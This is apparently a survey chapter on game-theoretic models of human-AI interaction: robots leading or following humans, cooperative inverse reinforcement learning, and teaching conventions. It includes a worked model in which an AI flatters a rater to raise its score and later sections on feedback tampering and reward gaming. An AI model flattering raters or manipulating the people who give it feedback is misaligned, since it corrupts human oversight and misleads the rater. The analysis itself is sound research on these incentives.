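In the driving models, the car and the driver have different objectives. In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same reward, so the robot's influence on the human looks more benign. The robot still has a reason to influence the human whenever the human has less information than it does.

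Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot arm clearing a table together over three rounds. The score in each round is the number of objects in the bins. The person does not know that the robot may knock a bin of cups off the table, or that it cannot lift the farther bottle while there is water in it. The robot leads by choosing a row of this table, and the person responds by choosing a column:

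| | Clear cups | Also move bin | Also move bin and empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Pick up nearest bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Pick up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the model predicts that the human will only clear cups, whatever the robot does. Each time she sees the result of a robot action, she learns the best response to that action with probability 0.9.

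The robot's best policy is to try to pick up both bottles in the first round, even though it will fail. The first round is then worth 0, the second $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, and the third 3.96, because she has had two chances to learn. The total is 7.56, compared with 6 for doing nothing and 6.78 for always picking up the nearest bottle. With only two rounds, doing nothing would be better, worth 4 compared with 3.6 for failing on purpose, because there would be too little time to benefit from what she learned.

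Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this policy with one that assumes the person learns everything about the robot from any single action. Under the second policy, the robot starts with the nearest bottle, which scores 1 immediately, and moves on to both bottles in the second round. But the person learns nothing about the water in the other bottle from seeing the robot knock over a bin. If she learns only about the action she has seen, the robot's expected total is 4.6.

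In an experiment with 60 participants, the policy that failed early scored 42% higher when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked them what they had learned and told the robot. The participants were less predictable than the model assumed. After the first failure, 73% knew to empty the bottle, compared with the model's 90%, and a few emptied it in the first round with no reason to think the robot needed it.

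This influence benefits the human, as measured by their shared score, and it works by showing her something true about the robot. But the model depends on the robot having the right payoff table. If she would rather keep the water, the robot would still sacrifice the first round to teach her to pour it out. Her refusal would not change the robot's table, because only the human learns in this model.

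### When the human is wrong about the world

The robot can correct the human's mistake in the table-clearing task, but in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) consider a human whose mistake persists. She and the AI have the same reward but disagree about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. In the model, the AI's beliefs are correct. The AI commits to a policy, and she responds with the policy that is best according to her own beliefs. The AI can do better by planning for those beliefs than by assuming she shares its own.

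In one of their simulations, the two share control of a car. Faster lanes are riskier, and the human overestimates the risk. She can override the AI, but each override has a cost. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the AI should do:

| Lane | Value according to the AI | Value according to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 6 |
| Middle | 8 | 5.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 3 |

If an override lowers the payoff by 1, moving to the slow lane is worth 5 to her. An AI that ignores her beliefs picks the fast lane, which she values at 3, so she overrides it and they get 5. An AI that plans for her response picks the middle lane, which she values at 5.5, so she leaves it alone. If the AI is right, they get 8.

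The simulations of Dimitrakakis and colleagues followed this pattern. Policies that planned for the human's beliefs did considerably better than one that ignored them. When the penalty for overriding the AI was small, ignoring her beliefs was even worse than giving her full control, because she incurred the penalty and ended up with the policy she would have chosen anyway.

They also found that the AI came closer to the best possible result as the penalty for overriding it increased. In the example, if the penalty is 4, she will tolerate even the fast lane, and she and the AI get 10. But this is an improvement only because the AI's beliefs are right. If hers are right instead, the high penalty leaves them with 3, when she could have had 6 by driving herself. With the lower penalty, the AI would have chosen the middle lane and they would have got 5.5.

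Dimitrakakis and colleagues define an agent's influence as the most it can change the probabilities of what happens next by changing its action, and measure it under each player's beliefs. Their guarantee on the AI's gain includes a term that grows with the ratio between the real effect of a change in the AI's policy and the effect the human perceives. An AI can exploit the gap between these effects to help someone who would otherwise get in the way of her own goals, but if its model of the world is wrong, the gap also makes its mistakes harder for her to notice.

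### Leading in order to learn the goal

The robots above start with a reward and use the human's response to pursue it. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot still leads, but only the human knows the shared reward. In the paper's example, the human is trying to reach a target in a maze, and the robot can unlock doors but does not know where the target is.

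At the start of each episode, the robot commits to which doors it will open, in effect designing a maze, and the human then takes the best route through it. Her route rules out any reward under which a different route would have been better. A single maze can mislead the robot because several possible targets may lie along the same path. A new layout separates them, so the robot chooses its policy partly for how much her response will reveal. In experiments, this gave much better estimates of the reward than watching her in one fixed environment.

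Kleine Büning and colleagues write that their goal is generally "not to steer the human towards certain behaviour". The robot still has an influence incentive, because it chooses a maze according to the route it predicts the human will take. It uses this influence to learn what she wants. It begins with no fixed view of her reward, and her responses correct its estimate, so an early mistake need not last. She may have to take some awkward routes in the process, and the inference still depends on a correct model of how she chooses them.

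A skilled human can also make it harder for a robot leader to learn, a problem that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call the curse of expertise. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* studies a robot that acts first and an expert who always gives the best response for their shared reward. In one example, a self-driving car makes aggressive lane changes. Other drivers slow down or steer away every time, so there is no crash, and aggressive driving appears to work as well as careful driving.

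Their worst case has a simple form. The robot chooses a vector $a$, the expert chooses a number $b$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$(1-b)\,\theta \cdot a + b\,(1 - \Delta)$$

where $\theta$ is the direction the robot should discover and $\Delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. By choosing $b = 1$, the expert secures $1-\Delta$ whatever the robot has done. She does this unless $a$ is already close to $\theta$, so almost everything the robot tries earns exactly the same reward. With $d$ features in the reward, the number of rounds needed to bring the average shortfall below $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$. If the expert instead let the robot choose $b$ as well, the average shortfall would shrink roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, which is far quicker when $d$ is large.

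A person's expertise can sometimes help the robot. If she finishes whatever the robot leaves undone, such as carrying a box the rest of the way from where the robot dropped it, the robot can watch where she goes and copy her. Zhao and colleagues prove that the total shortfall then grows only as $(\log T)^2$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ if the robot cannot see what she does.

The lane-change example also suggests a problem for cars that lead in real traffic. A car that cuts in and learns from the results will collect evidence that cutting in is safe, because other drivers brake to avoid it. Its reward is flawed because it counts crashes but not the effort of avoiding them. If the reward included that effort, an aggressive lane change would score worse than a careful one even when nobody crashed, and the car could learn to distinguish them.

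## The human leads: teaching a robot that responds

Zhao and colleagues showed that an expert who only reacts to a robot can hide her goal by compensating for the robot's mistakes. If she goes first, she can show the robot what she wants.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of this situation. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, their actions $a_H$ and $a_R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot has to infer it from her actions.

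In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes an expert who behaves as if nobody were watching. Here the human also benefits from what the robot does later, so she has a reason to help it learn. The robot's objective throughout is to maximize her reward. If it observes that she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the best pair of policies the two players could agree on before the human learns $\theta$. They show that the robot's policy needs only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about $\theta$, so the robot can forget the rest of the history. They acknowledge that real people and robots cannot agree on policies in advance, which leaves a coordination problem.

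### Why an expert's demonstration is not always the best lesson

In the simplest version of the game, the human demonstrates and then the robot acts alone. In an example from the paper, the two players make paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to the human, and staples, each worth $1 - \theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

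A human who acts as if she were alone makes two of whichever item she values more. She makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly ½. The robot's best response is to work out which values of $\theta$ would explain her choice and maximise reward for their average. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If she makes two staples, $\theta$ is below ½ and averages ¼, so the robot expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

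| Human makes | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $\theta < ½$ | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | $\theta = ½$ | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | $\theta > ½$ | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

A human who anticipates these responses compares the totals in the last column. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her in the demonstration and one of each is worth 1, but the totals are 46.92 and 51. Choosing one of each therefore gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains about 4 overall. The same reasoning applies whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

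The robot has no reason to change its responses when she does this, so the new pair of policies is an equilibrium. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because a human with a clear preference already teaches the robot correctly by acting as if alone. The example still proves that an expert's demonstration is not always the best response to a robot that expects one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the expert assumption deliberately.

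They also ran a larger test in simulation. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward depends on either 3 or 10 features of each location. One simulated human takes the route with the most reward. The other chooses her route $\tau$ by maximising

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

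where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the route, $\phi_\theta$ is the total that the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward she will sacrifice to teach. In one example with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other. The teacher visits both.

Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the teacher did better than the expert on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. The other two measured how far the estimate was from the true value, and on these the teacher's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching can help this kind of robot but doesn't show that people would teach this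 way.

The robot's assumptions about the simulated human affected how well she could teach it. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to be good at the task but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection is also hard to teach, because many different rewards have the same best route, so demonstrating that route doesn't show which reward she has.

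### Why this counts as a human-led model

In the general form of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, neither player leads, because both act at every step. The two-phase version is closer to a Stackelberg game with the human as leader, though they do not call their model one. The human chooses her demonstration by predicting how the robot will respond to it. After she finishes, the robot gives its best response to the demonstration it observed.

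A textbook follower needs to know only what the leader did, but the robot's response to two staples also depends on what the human would have made if her $\theta$ had been different. Strictly, then, the leader commits to a policy that gives a demonstration for every $\theta$, and the robot has to know or guess that policy.

Who leads also matters less, at least in theory, when both players have the same payoffs. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that the best equilibrium of such a game is also the Stackelberg equilibrium whichever player leads. Either leader would want the pair of policies with the highest shared reward, and the follower would have no reason to deviate from it.

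An algorithm can therefore solve the game in a different order from the players' moves. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, the human acts first and the assistant responds, but their algorithm searches over the assistant's policies and computes the human's best response to each. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) also computes the human's best action from the robot's plan. The method cut the time to solve a small cooking task with three possible recipes from 395 seconds to 0.1 seconds.

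These results assume that the players end up with matching policies. If they have not agreed on anything in advance, each has to guess how the other reasons, and a wrong guess can lead to poor outcomes.

### Literal and pedagogic players

A literal human pursues her goal as if she were alone, and a literal robot assumes this when it interprets her actions. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach a literal robot. A pedagogic robot, which some papers call pragmatic, assumes that she is teaching in this way.

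In the cooking task of Malik and colleagues, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot has to infer which. Both recipes need bread and meat. A literal human starts with any ingredient her recipe needs, which often doesn't reveal the recipe. A pedagogic human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, because the sandwich has none. If she wants the sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but a pedagogic robot infers that she wants it, because she would have reached for the tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

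In simulation, the pedagogic pair always made the right recipe, while the literal pair failed up to half the time. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) found a similar gap in a task with four recipes and a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The pedagogic pair succeeded 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. When the human's choices were much more erratic, the rates fell to 29% and 24%, because neither robot could infer much from them.

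Teaching also depends on a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The reverse convention, where the blue button means red and the red button means blue, works equally well if both players expect it, and neither gains by switching alone. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but both are equilibria.

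### A limit on what a literal robot can believe

A literal robot can leave the human with no way to get what she wants, even though it shares her reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more are needed. The human places one, and the robot sees this and places the last. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

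They model four levels of reasoning, in which each player assumes that the other is one level below:

| Level | Player | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Literal human | She is working alone |
| R1 | Literal robot | The human is H0 |
| H2 | Pedagogic human | The robot is R1 |
| R3 | Pedagogic robot | The human is H2 |

Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and let $b$ be the probability that the robot gave to this before she moved. She places her block at the side. R1 reasons that H0 would certainly do this if she wanted the wide shape. If she wanted the tall shape, she could start with either block, so she would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in the wide shape is

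$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest probability R1 can assign to the wide shape after one move, and it holds only if H0 never makes a mistake. If she were less reliable, R1 would learn even less from her move.

If she places her block at the side, R1 places the last block there too only if its belief in the wide shape is then above ½, which requires $b$ to be above ⅓. When $b = 0.2$, she gets the tall shape wherever she places her block. If she places it at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to ⅓, so it completes the tall shape by putting the last block on top. If she places it on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it by adding the last block at the side.

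Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the human cannot correct it in time. The robot has the right objective and updates its beliefs correctly given its assumptions about the human, but the human has no move that would signal "wide" strongly enough.

### How expecting to be taught removes the limit

H2 chooses her move by predicting R1's response. In this model R1 is slightly unreliable: it usually takes the action it thinks is better, but it is more likely to take the other one when the difference between them is small. With $b = 0.2$ and a moderate amount of this noise (a rationality parameter of 1), R1 responds to a block on top by wrongly adding another on top 12% of the time. After a block at the side it is less sure of the goal, and it adds another at the side 34% of the time. These probabilities give H2 the following expected rewards:

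| Human's goal | Places block at side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **Tall** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape would be indifferent between the two placements if she were alone. Once she accounts for the robot, she prefers to start on top, because the robot is then less likely to make a mistake. So if H2 always takes her better option, she places a block at the side only when she wants the wide shape. R3's model of H2 includes this, so a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape to 1 from any starting value above zero.

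Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 form an optimal pair whenever every goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by sending it, so no further levels of reasoning are needed. The paperclip example does not meet these conditions, because three possible demonstrations are too few to distinguish every value of $\theta$ and teaching sometimes slightly reduces the human's reward.

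The argument depends on R1 being noisy. If R1 always took its best action and $b$ were below ⅓, both of the human's moves would end in the tall shape, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either. As R1 becomes more reliable, her preference shrinks exponentially, so she has to be closer to perfectly rational for her move to stay a clear signal. Real people are unlikely to do this calculation. More plausibly, they would adopt the resulting convention anyway, since starting on top is natural if you want the tall shape.

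In its tests, the paper computes what each robot would believe for a range of priors and levels of human rationality. R1's belief levelled off at $2b/(1+b)$, while R3's approached 1, even from a prior of 0.01 if the human was rational enough. These calculations confirm the formulas, but the paper reports no trials with people.

### When the robot expects a teacher and does not get one

A human who doesn't know the convention may send a signal by accident. If she wants the tall shape and acts literally, she places her block at the side half the time, and R3 then confidently builds the wide shape. With $b = 0.2$ and players who always take their best action, the four possible pairs build the right shape this often:

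| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 60% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this pattern is general. Write $U$ for the shared payoff, $H_L$ and $H_P$ for the literal and pedagogic human, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ for the two robots. In any common-payoff game,

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

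The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. Second, the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because she has adapted to it. Third, the literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help. The proof requires only that the human do no worse with the literal robot by teaching than by acting literally, so her teaching need not be a perfect response.

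So if the robot is going to be wrong about the human, it is safer to assume that she is literal. Malik and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in their cooking simulations a year earlier. With fully rational humans, a literal robot and a pedagogic human always made the right recipe, while a pedagogic robot and a literal human did so 74% of the time.

Which robot to build depends on how many people teach, so the choice can't be made from the ranking alone. In the block task with $b = 0.2$, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach.

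Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved around a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would also earn that person's points. Milli and Dragan then gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic robot and measured how often each identified the true reward function.

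The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who were not teaching, as the theory predicts. The literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts the opposite for people who teach in the way the pedagogic robot expects, so these people must not have been teaching that way.

Part of the explanation is that some of them were not teaching much. The literal model fit 89.7% of participants in the first group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of those in the second better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one after this drop, so people must also have behaved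 in ways that the mixture does not capture.

A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the demonstrations much better than either one alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better than the pedagogic robot at identifying the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse inferences. Their proof uses a small invented dataset in which one goal is twice as common as the other, while the robot assumes that the two are equally common. The worse model of behaviour happens to compensate for this wrong prior. The proof does not explain why better prediction did not improve inference in the experiment.

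A pilot study by Malik and colleagues gives weak evidence in the other direction. Twelve participants cooked with a "student" robot that expected to be taught and an "observer" that did not, and the experimenters told them which was which. Across all tasks, the student's advantage was marginal (p = 0.08). The student was clearly better only in the hardest task, which had five possible recipes, and the robots did not differ in tasks with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student.

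Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either. If people teach whether or not the robot expects it, using the pedagogic robot carries less risk. But most of the participants were young people with technical backgrounds, and the task lasted two moves.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. The block task supports part of this. With $b = 0.2$, someone who wants the wide shape never gets it from a literal robot but always gets it from a pedagogic one, whether or not she means to teach, because she starts at the side either way.

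People who want the more common tall shape but do not know the convention lose out, because they get the wrong shape half the time. They could avoid this by starting on top, whereas nothing a person does will get the wide shape from a literal robot. The reply is therefore a good argument for the pedagogic robot if what matters is whether the human can get what she wants. It does not contradict the theorem about average payoffs, and the pedagogic robot helps only people who know, or can find out, how it will interpret their actions.

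### A larger test with a fixed human model

All these tasks have only a few possible goals or features. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to a building task based on Minecraft. The human has a house plan, and the assistant has to infer it from her actions. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human, then trained the assistant to give the best response to it. They built the human model from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combining imitation of their actions with a search for actions that advance the goal. The assistant's neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

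| Assistant | Actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others itself.

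The human model commits first, but it is not a full leader, because it is not designed to choose actions for what they will teach. The assistant is in effect a literal robot, and Milli and Dragan's theorem suggests that this is a reasonable default. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar approach to language-model assistants that can ask the user questions. It also tests the assistant on simulated users who differ from the assistant's internal model, which is a fairer test than using users who match it.

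An assistant that treats the human's policy as fixed can still have an incentive to influence her actions. Her policy is a rule for reacting to the state of the house, and the assistant changes that state. Because its search predicts her next actions, the assistant can choose a move for its effect on them. Influencing her increases the shared reward only if it gets more of the house built correctly.

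To help a weaker training method, Laidlaw and colleagues kept the human model the same but tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

### What each player can influence

When the human demonstrates first and the robot acts afterwards, the human's calculation includes the influence term. In the paperclip example, she gives up 0.02 because of how her choice will affect the robot's beliefs. The robot's calculation has no such term, because it can't change a demonstration that is already over.

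This protection holds even if the robot has the wrong objective. A robot whose objective was to make staples regardless of $\theta$ could ignore her demonstration, which would be harmful, but it could not get her to give a different one. A shared reward offers weaker protection because it works only if the reward is correct.

The designer can still shape the demonstration in advance by choosing how the robot will interpret it. In the block task, a human who wants the tall shape starts on top because of how she expects the robot to interpret her move. The robot itself regains an incentive to influence her if it acts while she is still teaching, as in Minecraft, or if it expects her to teach it again. It also has this incentive if she gives feedback after it acts, because its actions can then affect her feedback.

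## Committing to an action versus committing to a feedback rule

A robot cannot change a demonstration once a person has finished it. People also guide AIs by scoring what they do. Because the score depends on what the AI does, a rater can commit in advance only to a feedback rule, a fixed mapping from the AI's behavior to the score or correction she gives. A teacher who hands out a marking scheme before an exam has committed to such a rule.

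The human leads in both cases, but under a feedback rule her response depends on what the AI does. For example, a rater might commit to a rule that gives higher scores to answers that praise her. The AI has no incentive to try to influence the rule, because she chose it first and will not change it, but it still has an incentive to praise her, because praise raises its score.

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower rather than to a single action. Chasnov and colleagues describe such a rule as an incentive that steers the follower towards the leader's preferred outcome. Either a person or a machine can commit to one. When a person leads an AI this way, the rule has to respond to the AI's behaviour, because a score that never changed would give the AI no guidance. But the rule may also reward behaviour the leader did not mean to reward. Garrido-Merchán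 (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats a reward function as a commitment by its designer. On this view, an AI that finds unintended ways to earn reward is a follower exploiting a flawed commitment.

### A rater and a flatterer

Suppose an AI answers questions, a rater scores the answers, and the AI only has to decide how much to flatter her. It chooses an amount of flattery $s$, and her feedback rule lets a share $k$ of it into the score. Flattery also costs the AI something, perhaps because it takes up space in the answer, so the AI gains

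$$ks - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

If the rater scored on first impressions, she would let in a share of 0.6. She can lower this by checking the answers more carefully, which takes effort. Her loss is the flattery that reaches the score plus the cost of checking:

$$ks + (0.6 - k)^2$$

Setting the derivative of the AI's gain to zero with $k$ fixed gives its best response, $s = k$. The same step for the rater gives $k = 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}s$, so she checks more when the AI flatters more.

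An **unresponsive rater** never checks, so $k$ stays at 0.6 and the AI chooses $s = 0.6$.

With **no leader**, each player best-responds to the other. Substituting $s = k$ into her best response gives $k = 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}k$, so $s = k = 0.4$.

**The human leads.** She knows the AI will set $s = k$, so her loss becomes $k^2 + (0.6-k)^2$. This is lowest at $k = 0.3$, and the AI responds with $s = 0.3$.

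**The AI leads.** It can predict her response, $k = 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}s$, so its gain becomes $(0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}s)s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = 0.6s - s^2$. The gain is highest at $s = 0.3$, and she responds with $k = 0.45$.

| Case | $s$ | $k$ | Flattery in score | Cost of checking | Rater's loss | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive rater | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| No leader | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
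| Human leads | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| AI leads | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.0225 | 0.1575 | 0.09 |

### Why flattery survives when the rater leads

When the rater leads, the AI flatters half as much as it would with no checking at all. Some flattery remains because the AI takes $k$ as fixed and flatters until the loss from a little more would equal the gain. As long as $k$ is above zero, the first bit of flattery brings a net gain.

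She could stop the flattery completely by setting $k = 0$. Checking that thoroughly would reduce her payoff by 0.36, exactly as much as never checking would. If checking reduced her payoff by only a tenth as much, she would lower $k$ to about 0.055, and the AI would still flatter her by that amount. She would accept this remaining flattery because it harms her less than the extra checking needed to remove it.

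She could do better with a rule that made her checking depend on the flattery. Suppose she commits to accept answers without checking if the AI does not flatter her, and to check so thoroughly that no flattery gets through if it does. Flattery would then only lower the AI's payoff, so it chooses $s = 0$, and her loss is zero because she never has to carry out the threat. The AI still has an influence incentive, but the threat of checking deters it from acting on that incentive.

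This rule works only if she can notice flattery without effort and keeps her word. If the AI flattered her by 0.1 anyway, she would lose 0.36 by carrying out the threat but less than 0.06 by choosing her best response, $k = 0.55$. An AI that expected her to back down would flatter her.

### Why a leading AI holds back

A leading AI also counts how its flattery changes the rater's rule. The derivative of its gain is

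$$\underbrace{k - s}_{\text{rule held fixed}} + \underbrace{s\,k'(s)}_{\text{influence term}}$$

where $k'(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, the slope of her best response. At the no-leader equilibrium, the part with the rule held fixed is zero and the influence term is $-0.2$, so the AI gains by flattering less. It stops at $s = 0.3$, where the two parts are $0.15$ and $-0.15$. More flattery would pay under the rule she is using there, but it would also make her check more.

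So the AI has an incentive to influence only the score when it follows, but also the rule when it leads. The rater still loses least when the AI leads. She faces the same amount of flattery, 0.3, whoever leads, but when she leads she has to check heavily to keep it that low. When the AI leads, it limits its own flattery, so she can check less. This lets 0.045 more flattery into the score but saves her 0.0675 in checking. Both players prefer the AI to lead, much as both players in Başar's pursuit example preferred the evader to lead.

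This ranking depends on her becoming stricter when the AI flatters her. Suppose flattery makes her more lenient instead, so she responds with $k = 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{4}s$. With no leader, the result is again $s = k = 0.4$. But the influence term is now positive, so an AI that leads raises its flattery to 0.6. Her rule moves to $k = 0.45$, as before, but her loss is 0.2925 instead of 0.1575.

The ranking also depends on what her loss includes. If flattery misleads her even when it does not affect the score, and each unit of flattery adds a further 0.6 to her loss, she loses about 0.34 when the AI leads. When she leads, she lowers $k$ to 0.15 and loses about 0.32, so she is now better off leading.

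The AI's restraint also depends on the human being able to see how much it flatters. If she cannot tell a restrained AI from an unrestrained one, she will check both equally, and the AI gains nothing by holding back.

### A path test for influence incentives

An analyst can identify these incentives from a causal influence diagram without solving the game. The diagram is a graph with nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs, and arrows showing which of them affect which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define when an AI has an incentive to control a variable. The AI has this "instrumental control incentive" if, under every optimal policy, choosing its decision's effect on that variable separately from the decision's other effects would change its payoff.

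They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of numbers produces such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff.

The paper's example is a recommender system that earns a payoff from clicks. The posts it shows change the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so it may have an incentive to change her opinions. The opinions she held before seeing the posts also affect her clicks, but the recommender has no incentive to change those because it cannot.

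| Model | Paths through what the human does | What the AI has an incentive to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Human commits to a demonstration | None | Nothing |
| Human commits to a feedback rule | Answer → score → payoff | The score |
| AI commits first | Answer → score → payoff; answer → rule → score → payoff | The score and the rule |

We can check the definition against the flattery example. When the AI leads, it flatters by 0.3 and gains 0.09. If it could flatter that much while the rater checked as though it had not flattered her, $k$ would be 0.6 and the AI would gain 0.135. The gains differ, so the AI has an incentive to control her rule. When she leads, $k$ is 0.3 whatever the AI does, so the same comparison gives equal gains.

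The theorem covers a single decision-maker, but the flattery example has two. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the diagrams to several players by giving each player's decision rule its own node. It also separates changes made before the players choose their policies, which they can adapt to, from later changes, which they cannot. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses these nodes to model commitment by fixing the leader's rule before the follower chooses.

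If the AI leads, the human has not yet settled on her feedback rule when the AI commits to its policy, so the policy can affect her rule. If the human leads, her rule is already fixed and nothing the AI does can change it, though the AI's answer still affects her score.

A path does not show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not show the incentive's direction, since the arrow from flattery to the rule is the same whether flattery makes the rater stricter or more lenient. In the original example, adding this path to the AI's calculation reduces flattery from 0.4 to 0.3 and leaves the rater better off, so counting paths is a poor way to compare how safe two designs are.

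The answer also depends on whether the diagram shows the world or the AI's calculation. With no leader, the rater still checks more when the AI flatters her more, so the path through her rule exists in the world. The AI treats her rule as fixed, so it doesn't use that path. If it predicted her responses, it would start using the path, as the machine in the quadratic game would.

### Gaming a rule and tampering with it

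AI safety researchers call influence on the rule "feedback tampering", which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model, a model that predicts the score people would give. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering from "gaming", in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well under the existing reward function. Flattery is gaming if it raises a score under a fixed rule, but tampering if it makes the rater loosen her rule. A language model trained on user approval might have an incentive to do either.

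Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. The reward is

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

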